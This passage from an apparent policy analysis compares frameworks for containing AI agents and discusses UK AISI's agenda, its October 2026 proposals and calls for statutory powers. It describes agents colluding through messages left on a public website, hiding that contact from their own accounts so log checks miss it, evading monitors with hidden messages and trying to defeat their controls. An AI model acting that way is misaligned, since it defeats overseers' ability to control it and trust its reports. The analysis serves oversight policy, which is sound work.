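ElBendary argues that a verifier can detect collusion by comparing the logs with an agent's account of what it did, because contact outside approved channels would appear in the account but not in the logs. But an agent that wanted to hide the contact would also leave it out of its account, so the two records would agree. Such a comparison might well have missed the contact in AISI's July incident, when agents found messages that others had left on a public website.

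### When nobody governs all the agents

Reid and colleagues sort groups of agents by who can govern them. Under "singular governance", one organisation controls every agent. Under "federated governance", several organisations share an environment and agree on rules. In "open environments", agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority.

If the coding agent works only with the company's other agents, the company can stop all of them when something goes wrong. If it exchanges code with a supplier's agent, the company can stop its own agent but has to rely on an agreement with the supplier to stop the other. On the open internet, the company may not know who runs the other agent. Containment tests become less informative with each step, because the company can examine its own boundary but can't rehearse shutting down someone else's agent.

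The agenda's central case, an agent inside an AI company, falls under singular governance. Internet access in effect moved the agents in AISI's cyber tests into an open environment, although the tests had appeared to fall under singular governance because AISI ran every agent. The outcome then depended partly on a stranger who, unpaid, checked the malicious code and refused it.

Reid and colleagues also consider failures that can happen even when no single agent is misaligned. Agents could interact too fast for humans to oversee, or their messages could drift into a form that people can't follow. Other dangers they list, such as agents that evade monitoring with hidden messages, are closer to those in AISI's agenda. The agenda also includes work on collusion, but mostly for cases where a developer can change every agent involved. For some of the risks that cross organisations, Reid and colleagues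 find that no existing body is in a position to act.

### How the threat assumptions differ

| Work | What it assumes about agents | Where it expects trouble | Evidence that its measures work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's agenda | They may try to defeat their controls | Inside AI companies | Planned tests against simulated attackers |
| Moon and Varshney | They may output any action at all | Where the framework acts on the world | A machine-checked proof, with two sample workflows |
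| Siddik | They can hack, and their task may conflict with the boundary | Test environments | Published research and preliminary incident accounts |
| ElBendary | Any of them may be hijacked, including the orchestrator | Business processes | Reasoned arguments and a hypothetical example |
| Reid and colleagues | They may fail together even if each works alone | Between organisations | A selective review of research, with industry consultation |

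*Containment Verification* is closest to the agenda in its view of the agent, since neither relies on the agent's good intentions, but they differ over what to do next. Moon and Varshney classify AI control as a method that acts on the model and gives only experimental evidence. This describes monitoring tests fairly but leaves out the agenda's affordance restrictions, which work outside the model just as a verified framework does. The two approaches would work well together. A company could prove that its framework enforces a permission, then use AISI-style tests to find out what harm an agent can do with the permissions it has left.

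Siddik's assumption best fits the incidents of 2026, because in most of them the agent was pursuing its assigned task and a boundary was either in the way or missing.

### AISI's October proposals

AISI's best-practice post of 12 October 2026 is its most direct attempt to get developers to adopt such measures. It followed a speech on 22 September in which the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, committed the UK to working towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with appropriate transparency. Drawing on three years of testing models, AISI argued that AI progress had outpaced several practices companies use to manage risk and oversee their systems, and proposed new ones.

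The proposals are voluntary, and AISI wants to develop them with companies, other governments and technical bodies such as the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

Even a voluntary standard for describing and testing an agent's boundary would give customers and insurers something specific to ask for, and Parliament could refer to it in any future legislation. It would have little effect on a company that declined to follow it and whose customers didn't ask for it.

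### Whether AISI needs legal powers

Critics of this arrangement point to how easily AISI can lose access. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. AISI later regained access.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants Parliament to fill the gaps, which include the lack of statutory powers to obtain models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, and any power to restrict or halt a deployment. It discusses internal deployment under a heading that calls for "enforceable containment", which goes well beyond anything AISI has proposed. The committee thinks legislation alone won't be enough and recommends combining it with a duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal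 penalties for misuse and an international convention.

The main reply is that voluntary cooperation has worked. Cavanaugh and Camilleri worry about dependence on company goodwill, but still call AISI "highly effective" and credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. The committee itself says voluntary cooperation made AISI's "invaluable work" possible. Companies may also be more willing to show their weaknesses to a technical partner than to a regulator that could penalise them. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as treading "a delicate path", keeping the UK in touch with American and Chinese developments as calls for regulation grow.

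Legal powers would also have limited reach. The committee acknowledges that most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, outside the UK's jurisdiction. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model in the country, which would give AISI some leverage over released models. But the agenda mainly concerns agents that companies use internally, perhaps months before they sell anything.

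Still, the defence based on past cooperation doesn't cover what happens when AISI and a company disagree, which is the committee's strongest point. AISI might find that an agent can get past its limits, and the company might keep using it anyway. A good working relationship makes that less likely but gives AISI no remedy if it happens. Powers could stay with ministers or a separate regulator, which would let AISI remain a technical adviser.

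*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that nations should unite behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems.
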